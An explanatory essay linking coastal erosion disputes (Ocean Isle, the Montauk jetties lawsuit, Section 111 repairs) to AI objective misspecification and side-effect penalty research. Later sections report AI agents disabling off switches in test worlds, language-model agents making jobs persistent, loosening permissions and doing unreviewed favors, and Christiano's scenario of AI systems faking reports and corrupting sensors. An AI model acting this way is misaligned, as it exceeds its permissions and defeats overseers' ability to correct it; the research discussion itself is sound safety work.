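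The N.C. Coastal Resources Commission Science Panel wants any new projects to have impartial scientific review, with help from independent experts and the state. It also recommends comparing a project's results with what would probably have happened without it, and rejecting projects whose harm cannot be reduced to an acceptable level. Ocean Isle's arrangement falls short of this because the town relies on its own consultants for monitoring and its baseline is a single survey of a newly filled beach.

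Repealing the ban would also put the existing safeguards in doubt, because the statute's requirements for thresholds, funding and removal are conditions of an exception to the ban. But repeal might not allow seawalls right away, because the commission has its own rule against permanent structures on the ocean shore. That rule would stay in place unless legislators overrode it or the commission changed it.

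## Montauk Harbor, where neighbors lost their erosion lawsuit

Two jetties protect the entrance to Montauk Harbor, near the eastern end of Long Island. Sand drifts from east to west there, so the beach east of the jetties has grown while the shore to the west has eroded. Property owners west of the jetties began suing over the erosion in 2011. A jury found the Town of East Hampton, which includes Montauk, liable in 2018, but the judge overturned the verdict and an appeals court upheld her decision in September 2021. The West Hampton Dunes homeowners had avoided the risk of losing in court by settling in 1994.

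### Who controlled the jetties

A development company run by the entrepreneur Carl Fisher built the jetties in 1926, when the harbor was mainly a private yacht club. The company failed during the Great Depression, and the town urged the federal government to keep the harbor open. In 1941 the company gave the town the jetties and the land under the harbor. The next year the town granted the federal government a permanent easement (a right to use someone else's property). Congress adopted the harbor as a federal navigation project in 1945, and the Army Corps of Engineers finished extending the jetties in 1968. This history comes from the appeals court's opinion in *Cangemi v. United States*, published by FindLaw.

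The Corps judged the project by whether boats could use the harbor safely. The harbor is New York's largest commercial fishing port, and the Corps found that large vessels had no other refuge within 50 miles in rough weather.

By 1994 the town was writing to the Corps about "severe downdrift scouring caused by the Federal jetties". The Corps recommended moving sand to the western shore in 1995 and agreed to a fuller study with the state in 2002, but the final report was not approved until 2021. Before then, the Corps rejected changes to the jetties because only removing both and closing the channel would restore the natural flow of sand. In 2014 it presented a $26 million plan that mainly improved navigation. A $41 million version would also have moved about 230,000 cubic yards of sand past the jetties and regularly moved more afterward.

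### What the owners had to prove

The eleven plaintiffs sought more than $25 million in damages and a court-ordered beach restoration estimated to cost $20 million, according to The East Hampton Star's *Town Not Liable for Erosion West of Montauk Jetties* (2019). They relied mainly on two kinds of claim under New York law.

A private nuisance is an interference with someone's use and enjoyment of their land. The owners had to show that the interference was substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant caused it, intentionally or negligently, by acting or failing to act. Failing to act counts only if the defendant had a legal duty to act. A defendant who knows that its conduct is causing harm and continues anyway can be found to have intended it, even without malice.

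Trespass is an unlawful intrusion onto someone's property, in this case by seawater. The defendant must have intended the act that led to the intrusion, and the intrusion must have been an immediate or inevitable result.

Suing the federal government adds another obstacle, because nobody can sue it without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many wrongs by federal employees, but not for discretionary decisions. This exception applies if no law or rule required a particular action and the decision was of a kind that could involve public policy. It protects the government even when officials abuse their discretion.

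### Why the claims against the Corps failed

The owners tried to avoid the exception by arguing that the Corps had missed mandatory deadlines for its study. The 2002 agreement with the state required the Corps to complete the work "expeditiously", and a 2012 Corps memo set a three-year limit for certain studies.

Neither document helped the neighbors. The agreement didn't define "expeditiously", and it let either side withdraw on 30 days' notice. The memo exempted any study for which a particular planning meeting had taken place by the end of 2011. Montauk's took place in 2006, so the time limit didn't apply.

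The owners also argued that policy could not explain the delay. The appeals court acknowledged that the delays were "significant (and largely unexplained)" but held that the government only had to show that policy could have influenced the decisions. The trial judge, Joanna Seybert, had rejected the immunity defense in 2016 before accepting it in 2017.

Seybert had also dismissed the owners' constitutional claims in 2013 because the owners had sued too late. One of those claims was that the government had taken their property without paying for it. Filing deadlines are a particular problem with erosion, which can continue for years before the damage seems worth a lawsuit.

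### The verdict and the reversal

That left the town as the only defendant. After a four-week trial in June 2018, the jury found it liable for private nuisance and trespass but not for public nuisance, which concerns rights shared by the public. Seven owners received a total of $355,961, or about $51,000 each. The total was less than 2 percent of what the plaintiffs had sought.

Seybert threw out the award on March 15, 2019. In her ruling, available from the Caselaw Access Project, she accepted that the jury had enough evidence to find that the jetties had at least worsened the erosion. The town had disputed this, arguing that the owners' expert could not separate the jetties' effect from other causes and had left out sea level rise, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Cangemi v. Town of East Hampton*. The owners lost because Seybert decided the town was not responsible for the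 jetties' effects.

Seybert ruled against the neighbors mainly because the town lacked control over the jetties. The town owned them, but the easement barred it from changing them, and the Corps decided how to maintain them. On this reasoning, the town's conduct was not the legal cause of the damage, even if the jetties moved the sand. The neighbors replied that the town could have trucked sand to their beach without touching the jetties, and a retired Corps official testified that no federal rule prohibited this. Seybert answered that the town had no duty to do so.

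The neighbors also lost because the town lacked intent. Seybert held that the town had done nothing to cause the erosion, though it had known about it for years. The appeals court looked at what the town knew in 1942, when it gave up control. Under New York law, a former owner can still be liable for a nuisance on the property if it created the nuisance or had reason to know about it at the time of the handover. The neighbors had presented no evidence that the town expected erosion in 1942.

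The jetties had stood for 16 years by then, so old photographs or surveys might have shown some erosion. But there may have been few neighbors to complain. A Corps planner said the jetties predated most development along the nearby shore, according to 27east's *Army Corps Lays Out Details Of Montauk Harbor Dredging Project*.

Seybert gave three more reasons for siding with the town:

- The jetties served the public by keeping the harbor open.
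- The owners had bought their homes long after the jetties were built.
- The town had tried to help.

All three concern responsibility, because they bear on whether the town behaved reasonably. The East Hampton Star's *Town Prevails in Protracted Montauk Erosion Lawsuit* (2021) lists them alongside control and intent, but Seybert used them only in a backup ruling that would have given the town a new trial if the appeals court had restored the verdict. The appeals court never had to decide whether they were valid.

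The evidence that the town tried to help is mixed. Some owners opposed a Corps project that would have required them to allow public access to the beach. But one of Seybert's examples is a 1975 objection to placing dredged sand east of the jetties, where it would have done little for the western shore. She also mentions proposals to truck sand west that the town board itself voted down. According to the appeals court, the board approved one plan to truck 5,000 to 10,000 cubic yards, and the town got permits but never moved the sand.

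### Who should have paid

The best argument for the result is that whoever has the power to prevent harm should be liable for it. Federal law prohibited the town from altering the jetties, so a judgment against it would have made local taxpayers pay for the Corps's choices. The owners may also have paid less for their land because of the erosion. Town Supervisor Peter Van Scoyoc said most of the properties in the worst area already had bulkheads, or retaining walls, when the current owners bought them.

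The best argument against the ruling is that it left the owners with nobody to hold responsible. The Corps, which controlled the jetties, was immune from suit, so the owners could sue only the town, which didn't control them. Yet the town had asked for the federal project and benefited from both the harbor and the wider public beach to the east. It could also have moved some of the sand from that beach.

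The ruling for the town seems right under New York law, at least on the evidence the owners presented. The federal immunity is harder to justify. It is meant to stop judges from making policy, and whether Montauk should have a harbor is a policy question. But a court could make the government compensate the neighbors while leaving the jetties in place. Defenders of immunity can reply that Congress should decide how to spend public money, and that large damage awards would influence which harbors the Corps maintains.

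Even without immunity, proving the cause of erosion can be hard. In *Ireland v. Suffolk County*, an earlier Long Island case that Seybert cited, a homeowner blamed dredging, jetties and groins for damage to her home. The court found that she had not proved they caused it and that, in any case, the county was not responsible for the Corps's decisions.

### Section 111, a repair program that does not require fault

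Congress created an alternative to lawsuits in Section 111 of the River and Harbor Act of 1968, which lets the Corps prevent or repair shore damage caused by federal navigation works, on public or private land. The Corps must find that the works caused the damage, but nobody has to prove negligence or intent. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authority for mitigation of shore damage attributable to navigation works (Section 111)*, the program also covers structures that others built and the federal government later adopted, as at Montauk.

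Homeowners cannot apply by themselves. The current law, in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, requires a state or local public body to agree to operate and maintain the repair. This sponsor must also provide any land and easements, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Continuing Authorities Program Section 111* (2025). The federal government pays the first $100,000 of the study. The government and the sponsor split the remaining study costs and the repair costs in the same proportion as the harbor project's construction costs. The federal share cannot exceed $15 million unless Congress specifically approves more.

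The Corps can also refuse to make a repair. Its policy digest, *EP 1165-2-1* (1999), describes use of the program as "not mandatory". A repair must be economically justified, which favors expensive property over cheap land. Because the decision is discretionary, an owner who sued over a refusal would probably face the same immunity defense as the Montauk plaintiffs.

The program's normal baseline is the erosion that would have occurred without the navigation works, and it does not aim to restore a beach to its historic width. The baseline is judged from when the government accepted responsibility for the works, so at Montauk it might exclude damage from the years when Fisher's company owned the jetties.

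To work out how much of the erosion the program can cover, Rosati (2011), in *Assessing the Impact of Federal Navigation Projects on Adjacent Beaches*, a Corps research note, gives the formula

P = 100 × (total erosion − background erosion) ÷ total erosion,

where P is the percentage caused by the navigation project. Background erosion is what would have happened anyway, for example because of rising seas. If a beach lost 200,000 cubic yards of sand and 80,000 of that was background erosion, P is 60 percent. If the background figure was really 120,000, P falls to 40 percent. Surveys from before a project are often missing or poor, so the answer can be very uncertain.

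Local interests normally pay to repair the remaining erosion, unless it qualifies for a separate federal beach project. Section 111 is less strict than a lawsuit in one respect, because it can still provide a partial repair when a project caused only some of the erosion.

### How often the Corps uses it

There seems to be no public count of completed Section 111 repairs. One completed repair is at Tall Timbers, where jetties had cut off sand to the downdrift shore. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers built a stone revetment there and added about 250 feet of beach.

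Rosati lists study reports on 27 places, and for 22 of them the reports all date from 1970 to 1982. Until 1986 the federal government paid the entire cost of a Section 111 project. Congress then introduced cost sharing and required a local sponsor to maintain the repair. These changes may have discouraged applications, but the list may also be incomplete, and the Corps may have studied the most obvious cases first.

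Section 111 has received little funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Authorities Programs (CAPs) of the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2025) reports $2.1 million for the whole country in fiscal year 2024, about a seventh of the federal limit for a single project. The year before, it received $1 million (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The Corps completed 19 projects in those two years across all of its small-project programs, but the report does not specify how many were under Section 111.

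In 2018, Congress told the Corps to carry out up to five Section 111 projects in New York and New England. A place qualified only if a study completed by the end of 2019 had found that a federal structure was blocking sand and causing erosion. Montauk's study was still a draft then, so it appears to have missed the deadline.

### Sand from the harbor

Montauk's western shore was eventually due to receive sand through a different program. In 2016 the Corps proposed spending $10 million on a 10-foot-wide beach and three groins there, according to Wright's *Army Corps Outlines Plans For Montauk Harbor* (2016). The Corps later chose to deepen the harbor channel and put the dredged sand on the eroded beach. DredgeWire's *Public Comment Period Open for the Lake Montauk Harbor Navigation Improvement Project* (2025) reports that Section 107, which pays for navigation improvements, authorizes this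 work.

The town first had to obtain easements to place the sand (The East Hampton Star, *Montauk Harbor Channel Dredging on Track*, 2023). The plan called for 110,000 cubic yards, less than half the amount in the $41 million plan of 2014 (Dredging Today, *Lake Montauk Harbor dredging project available for public comment*). Dredging began in November 2025, four years after the owners lost their appeal. Saving Seafood (2025) reported that it would continue through January 2026.

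## Incomplete objectives and penalties for side effects

At Ocean City, Oceanside and Montauk, jetties kept channels open for boats while nearby beaches lost sand. The objective did not include those beaches. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) used a mathematical model to work out when an AI system with an incomplete objective must do harm. Other researchers have tried to prevent such harm by penalizing side effects, meaning changes a system causes in things its objective does not include. Much of that work dates from 2018 to 2021 and used small simulated worlds. Researchers have since begun adapting it to language-model agents, AI systems that use a language model to choose actions such as editing files.

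### A model with missing attributes

The model has a person and a robot, which stands for any AI system. The person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers a higher level of each. A list of numbers, s, gives these levels, and a utility function U(s) combines them into one measure of how good the world is for that person.

Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is a continuous function that increases whenever any attribute increases. Once C(s) reaches zero, no attribute can rise unless another falls. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, bᵢ.

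The person cannot list all L attributes that matter, so the robot gets a proxy objective that depends on only J of them. These J attributes are the measured area. The robot then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as the limits allow.

Theorem 1 describes where this ends. If the proxy is continuous and always increases with the attributes it includes, and the world settles at some state s\*, then

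sₖ\* = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy leaves out.

In words, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor.

Suppose the world settled while some unmentioned attribute k was still above its floor. The robot could lower k slightly, which would bring C below zero and leave room to raise one of the attributes in the proxy. The new state would be possible and have a higher proxy score, so the world could not have settled. This proof holds however the robot searches and whichever attributes the person leaves out.

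### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that ranks posts in a social media feed. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100.

Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and each starts at 5. The squares add up to exactly 100, and the total utility is 20. The designer now tells the system to maximize only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The highest possible score comes from raising both to √50, or about 7.1, and letting diversity and well-being fall to zero. The steps along the way look like this:

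| Revenue + engagement quality (the proxy) | Diversity + well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 13 | 5.6 | 18.6 |
| 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The proxy has risen from 10 to 14.1 while total utility has fallen from 20 to 14.1. Most of the loss comes near the end. Utility falls by half a point as the proxy gains its first 2 points, but by almost 2 points as it gains the last 0.1.

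An incomplete proxy can also look successful at first. Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement quality at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.8 each, for a total utility of 17.6. As the system raises the proxy, total utility rises to 20, then falls to 14.1. A designer who checked the total only early on would conclude that the proxy was working.

The same arithmetic applies to two beaches that share one supply of sand. Suppose they have 100 units between them and each beach's value is the square root of its sand, so an extra unit adds most where there is least sand. With 50 units each, the beaches are worth 7.1 apiece, or 14.1 in total. If one town captures all the sand, its beach is worth 10 and its neighbor's is worth nothing. The town gains 2.9 and the neighbor loses 7.1, although no sand has disappeared. If a unit of sand were worth the same wherever it lay, the total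 would not change, and the only objection would be unfairness to the neighbor.

On a coast, the sediment budget limits what is possible. In an AI case, someone has to show that a limit exists and that the measured and unmeasured things compete under it. Users' attention is a plausible example because a person who spends an hour on one kind of post cannot spend it on another.

### How large the loss can be

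Theorem 1 is compatible with a mild outcome, since an attribute's floor might be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the outcome can be as bad as one likes. It establishes that these two statements are equivalent:

1. For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity.
2. For every u, every continuous and increasing proxy that uses fewer than L attributes, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that if the floor bₖ is below B, maximizing the proxy eventually brings utility to u or lower.

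The guarantee is weaker if the proxy score keeps returning toward its maximum without settling there. Utility then keeps dipping to u or lower, but it may recover in between.

The first statement means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. The argument for the second starts with the possible states whose utility is at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still lower attribute k a little, if the floor leaves room, and raise the score further. Any possible state with a higher score must have utility below u, so the robot ends up below u.

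The loss can grow quickly as the lower limit on an omitted attribute falls. Suppose two attributes, x and y, can add up to at most 10, and utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, so each further drop in an attribute lowers utility by more than the last. At 5 each, utility is about −0.01. If y can fall no lower than −5 and the proxy includes only x, the robot ends at x = 15 and y = −5, where utility is about −148. If the limit is −10, utility falls to about −22,000.

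The social media example does not behave this way, even though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Theorem 2 to explain it. Lowering the floors would make no difference because the squares of negative numbers also count toward the 100. Many real quantities also have natural floors. For example, the amount of sand on a beach cannot fall below zero. Theorem 1 is therefore probably the better guide to practical cases.

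### When an incomplete objective does no harm

The loss depends on a binding trade-off, in which raising some attributes requires lowering others. If the four attributes in the feed example start at 3, their squares add up to 36, well below the limit. The system can then raise revenue and engagement quality to 6.4 each without lowering diversity or well-being, which lifts total utility from 12 to 18.8. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, total utility is 14.1, still higher than at the start. Adding sand to a coast or inventing a better algorithm can create similar room by loosening a limit.

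Stopping early also avoids most of the loss, as the table shows. A groin partly stops trapping sand once it is full, but a program that keeps searching for a higher score may have no such stopping point.

The person can also change the proxy before it does damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is how much utility the person gains from the attribute for each unit of the shared limit it uses up. In the feed example this is 1/(2sᵢ), so an attribute at 2 has a sensitivity of 0.25 and an attribute at 6.8 has one of about 0.07. The person should put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy and revise the list as the levels change. Starting from 2, 2, 6.8 and 6.8, that means asking for more revenue and engagement quality until all four reach 5, and then stopping.

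This works only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it never reduces an unmentioned attribute without using the freed resources to increase the proxy. If the robot might be inefficient, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because it could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The robot must also change the world slowly relative to how often the person revises the proxy. A similar problem can arise at Ocean Isle Beach, where the shore east of the groin can move a long way between yearly surveys.

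In the model, the same person sets the objective and suffers if it is incomplete, so that person has a reason to correct it. A town that measures only its own beach has much less reason to correct its objective, because the loss falls on its neighbors. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that choosing an objective, options and constraints always involves value judgments. One problem they list is that a plan can serve narrow interests by ignoring other people's goals. Updating the proxy protects the neighbors only if they, or somebody acting for them, have a say in the update.

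AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2021 scenario *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes an extreme case of fixes that come too late. AI systems take over factories, investment and defense, and people can judge them only by results. When a system commits fraud or fakes a report, people add audits, cameras and penalties, and for a long time these fixes work. Eventually the systems also build and maintain the sensors, and nobody can tell a real warning from a false one. The systems then corrupt the sensors, so the records look perfect while people are dead or powerless. Christiano wrote that the story assumes a harder technical problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expected. The story describes how a failure could unfold but gives no evidence that one will.

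### Penalties for side effects

If the robot could keep every attribute the proxy leaves out constant, any gain in the proxy would be a real gain. But nobody has a complete list of those attributes. Side-effect penalties are meant to discourage large changes to the world without requiring such a list.

Researchers developed them for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, written at the AI company DeepMind, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

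total reward = task reward − β × d(s; s′).

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets how much that difference counts. Some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the reward for making the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few steps by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

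Relative reachability measures the difference by what the agent can no longer bring about. Let R(x; z) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state z. It is 1 if the agent is already there, smaller if the trip takes many steps, and 0 if the trip is impossible. With |S| for the number of possible states, the penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × the sum over all states z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0).

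This is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Only losses count, because the formula replaces any negative difference with zero.

Suppose the only thing that varies in a world is which of ten vases are broken, and travel time doesn't matter. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and a third raises it to 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, though each further vase adds half as much as the one before. An older method penalized the agent only for being unable to return to the baseline, so the first broken vase incurred the maximum penalty and the rest added nothing.

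Attainable utility preservation uses goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could earn under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects under each goal:

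penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the task reward and λ plays the same role as β. The division keeps the penalty on a similar scale in different worlds.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with many possible goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a random set of them will often avoid the spill. Because the penalty uses absolute values, gains in ability count against the agent too. An agent that disables its off switch gains the ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

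Both measures assess what the agent can do, which is a weakness when the harm falls on other people. Relative reachability assigns little or no penalty to a change the agent can easily undo, even if the person affected cannot undo it. A groin that its owner could remove next year would receive little or no penalty, although the downdrift neighbor cannot remove it and loses beach in the meantime.

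### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline matters as much for an AI agent as it does on a coast. The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, much as Ocean Isle Beach uses a survey from June 2022. But penalizing differences from that state gives the agent a reason to prevent harmless changes that would have happened anyway. Researchers call this interference.

An inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing all along, much like the usual baseline for federal repairs under Section 111. It solves the interference problem but creates an incentive for offsetting. If an agent's job is to rescue a vase that would otherwise have broken, it is penalized while the vase is intact because that differs from the baseline. The agent can earn its reward for the rescue and then break the vase to stop the penalty.

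Turner and colleagues introduced a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for a change, at the time it acts, and gains nothing by reversing it later. The comparison must also include delayed effects, because putting a vase on a conveyor belt does no damage until the vase reaches the end. To account for these effects, Krakovna and colleagues simulate what would happen after the action and after doing nothing, then compare the two futures.

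### Results in simulated worlds

To test the baselines, Krakovna and colleagues built worlds of a few squares in which an agent could finish its task with or without doing harm. The results for relative reachability and attainable utility were:

| World and harm to avoid | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: taking a dish off a belt before a diner can eat it | Failed | Passed | Passed |
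| Vase: returning a rescued vase to the belt, where it breaks | Passed | Mostly failed | Passed |
| Box: pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck | Passed | Passed | Passed |

A badly chosen penalty was worse than none in the sushi and vase worlds. On a scale where 1 is ideal behavior and 0 is harmful behavior, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, while most agents whose penalty used the wrong baseline scored 0 in both. The agent did need a penalty in the box world, where without one it took the shortest route and scored 0.

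The researchers tuned β separately for each penalty and world, choosing the value that produced the best behavior on a measure hidden from the agent. A real-world designer would not have that measure, so these results show the best the penalties can do.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five small worlds. Two were like the box and vase worlds. In the other three, the agent could bump into a person, disable its off switch or block a moving pallet. An agent without a penalty did harm in three worlds. Their own method, attainable utility preservation, avoided harm in all five when it used a stepwise baseline and simulated futures. Changing this method to penalize only losses made the agent disable the off switch. Relative reachability, which they tested with an inaction baseline, failed in the off-switch and vase worlds.

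As few as five random auxiliary goals discouraged the side effects. But when λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Finishing the task ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goals, so it incurred the maximum penalty. The net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, which is negative for any λ above 1.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes a larger test in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers separately score how much it disturbs green cells that don't affect its reward. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network generated from random exploration.

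On a task where new cells kept appearing at random, an agent with the attainable utility penalty caused 39 percent of the side effects of an ordinary agent and earned 11 percent more reward. On a task that involved removing red cells, it still caused about three-quarters as many side effects as the ordinary agent. An agent with a simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting state, caused far fewer side effects on the red-cell task but earned less reward, and it usually earned none where new cells kept appearing. When the researchers made the attainable utility penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

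### Problems the penalties did not solve

Doing nothing is not always safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction leads to a crash. A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so here it would compare every action with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Continuing to follow the road might be a better baseline, but someone would have to define the equivalent for every task.

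The stepwise baseline also removes useful kinds of offsetting. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. A good agent would close the door behind it. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase that would break as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Lindner and colleagues concluded that researchers still needed a baseline that would discourage an agent from breaking the rescued vase but encourage it to close the door.

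Small actions can also have large and unpredictable consequences, as when a slight movement changes the weather weeks later. A penalty on all differences from inaction would therefore apply to nearly everything an agent does. The agent would do nothing unless the penalty were too weak to prevent real harm. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts more accurately, because it can foresee more of these differences.

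Finally, the penalties do not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Attainable utility preservation penalizes an improvement as much as damage of the same size. Telling them apart requires some judgment about which changes people value, and the penalties were supposed to make that judgment unnecessary. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) tries to reduce the problem by rewarding an agent for staying able to do other tasks later. The definition of a side effect then depends on a list of likely future tasks. Such a list may be easier to write than a list of possible harms, but a designer can still leave tasks out.

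### Adapting the idea to language-model agents

Language-model agents cause side effects on real computers. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) classifies unsafe behavior by agents that received harmless instructions. In 77 cases, or 17.6 percent, wording such as "keep things up to date" led the agent to make a one-time job permanent by changing startup files or leaving programs running in the background. In another 41, a vague request to make files accessible led the agent to loosen permissions too widely. In 34, the agent installed software or changed system settings to make sure it succeeded. The researchers were looking for instructions that would produce such behavior, so the counts do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

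Exact relative reachability is no help here, because it compares every pair of possible states and nobody can list the states of a working computer. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the attainable utility penalty but replace its goals with overseers. These can be smaller language models that each score a proposed action for one concern, such as honesty or fairness. If qᵢ(s, a) is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

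Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

The system picks the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the main agent's own score for the action.

Earlier researchers had to choose λ in advance. Overman and Bayati adjust it after every step:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the harm observed in that step, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η controls the size of the adjustment. Harm above the target makes the system more cautious, and harm below it makes the system less so. They prove that the average harm cannot exceed α by more than an amount that shrinks as the number of steps grows. The proof assumes that the default action is harmless and that the system can observe the harm after each step.

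They tested the method in text adventure games where players face choices such as whether to steal or lie. The main agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025, with a smaller Claude model as the overseers. The results from ten runs of 100 steps in one game were:

| Target rate of violations | Actual rate | Average game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
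| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 35.0 |

At the 15 percent target, violations fell by about two-fifths with no loss of reward. Stricter targets reduced reward. The method also stayed close to its targets in a separate test on computer code.

This is an advance over choosing λ by trial and error, but it gives up part of the original aim, because the overseers look for named concerns and another model identifies the violations. A harm nobody listed can still go uncounted. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling an average does little to prevent rare disasters. A system could meet a 5 percent target over thousands of steps and still cause a catastrophe in one of them.

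Agents can also cause side effects by helping each other. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied agents that did one another favors without the review their workflow required. On tasks where a favor could do damage, 43.7 percent of completed favors harmed an absent team, even though a safe alternative was always available. A reliable safety check could block the harmful favors and allow the rest, but it would have to predict the effects on everyone outside the exchange. Where no such check exists, the researchers suggest telling agents about the damage their changes cause, which may lead them to choose safer changes but does not guarantee that they will.

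Other developers have put the restriction outside the agent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two such guards. Progent gives each action only the access it needs. POLAR, like relative reachability, aims to prevent changes that are hard to reverse, and it does this by blocking the actions that cause them. That would help prevent an agent from deleting a database, but it could miss an agent opening a folder to everyone. The agent can restore the folder's permissions in a second, but this doesn't remove any copies people have already made of the files.

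## Route-planning apps and AI agents that each serve one user

Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze look for the quickest route for each driver. When a highway is jammed, that route may run through a residential neighborhood. The app's proxy objective is the driver's travel time, which leaves out noise, danger and delay for the people who live along the way. This is the AI-related case closest to the coastal ones, because extra cars carry the harm to the neighbors and a town can count those cars.

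A similar problem can arise when people who share a budget or calendar each have their own AI agent. In 2026, researchers compared this arrangement with a single agent serving everyone.

### How each driver's quickest route can waste time

Suppose 4,000 drivers an hour use a highway that takes 30 minutes. A street through a nearby town takes 15 minutes when only residents use it, plus one minute for every 100 drivers who cut through. The first driver to leave the highway saves 15 minutes. Others follow until 1,500 have switched and the street also takes 30 minutes. If other cars have filled the space they left, so that the highway still takes 30 minutes, none of the 4,000 drivers ends up with a shorter trip. Each resident who drives along the street loses 15 minutes.

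This is selfish routing, and it ends in a user equilibrium, where no driver can save time by switching routes. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains that this equilibrium does not minimize congestion, because drivers ignore the delay they cause other people. In this example, the residents' delay is new harm rather than harm displaced from drivers, because no driver gains from it. If the highway speeds up as cars leave, drivers gain, and some of the residents' loss is displaced harm.

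Whether apps help drivers depends on what the drivers would have done without them. Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, shows this with an example of 100 cars and two routes to the same place. Each route has a slow stretch that always takes 20 minutes (taking his unit of time as ten minutes) and a busy stretch that takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every ten cars on it. A 2.5-minute shortcut joins the two busy stretches, so a driver who takes it avoids both slow ones.

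If nobody knows the shortcut, the cars split evenly and every trip takes 35 minutes. Once everybody has an app, half the drivers take the shortcut and every trip takes 37.5 minutes. But if drivers had known only the route with the shortcut before the apps, all 100 would have taken it, each trip would have taken 42.5 minutes, and the apps would have saved them five minutes. The final traffic is the same in both cases, so whether the apps lengthen or shorten trips depends on the baseline.

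### Two models with opposite results

In *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications*, Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016) modeled traffic in Los Angeles with two kinds of driver. Drivers with an app took the quickest route, and the rest knew little about small roads and preferred large ones. They then raised the share of drivers with an app and found that apps could add 340,000 vehicle miles an hour to local roads, a threefold increase, while traffic on high-capacity roads fell by only 10 percent (quoted in Boing Boing, *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets*, 2018). Total mileage fell because the routes were more efficient.

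In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues found nearly the reverse in simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. They requested real routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and raised the share of drivers following those routes from zero to 100 percent. Traffic moved toward highways and main roads. These roads make up about 6 percent of the network, but their share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18 to 36 percent in Florence, from 10 to 26 percent in Milan and from 26 to 34 percent in Rome.

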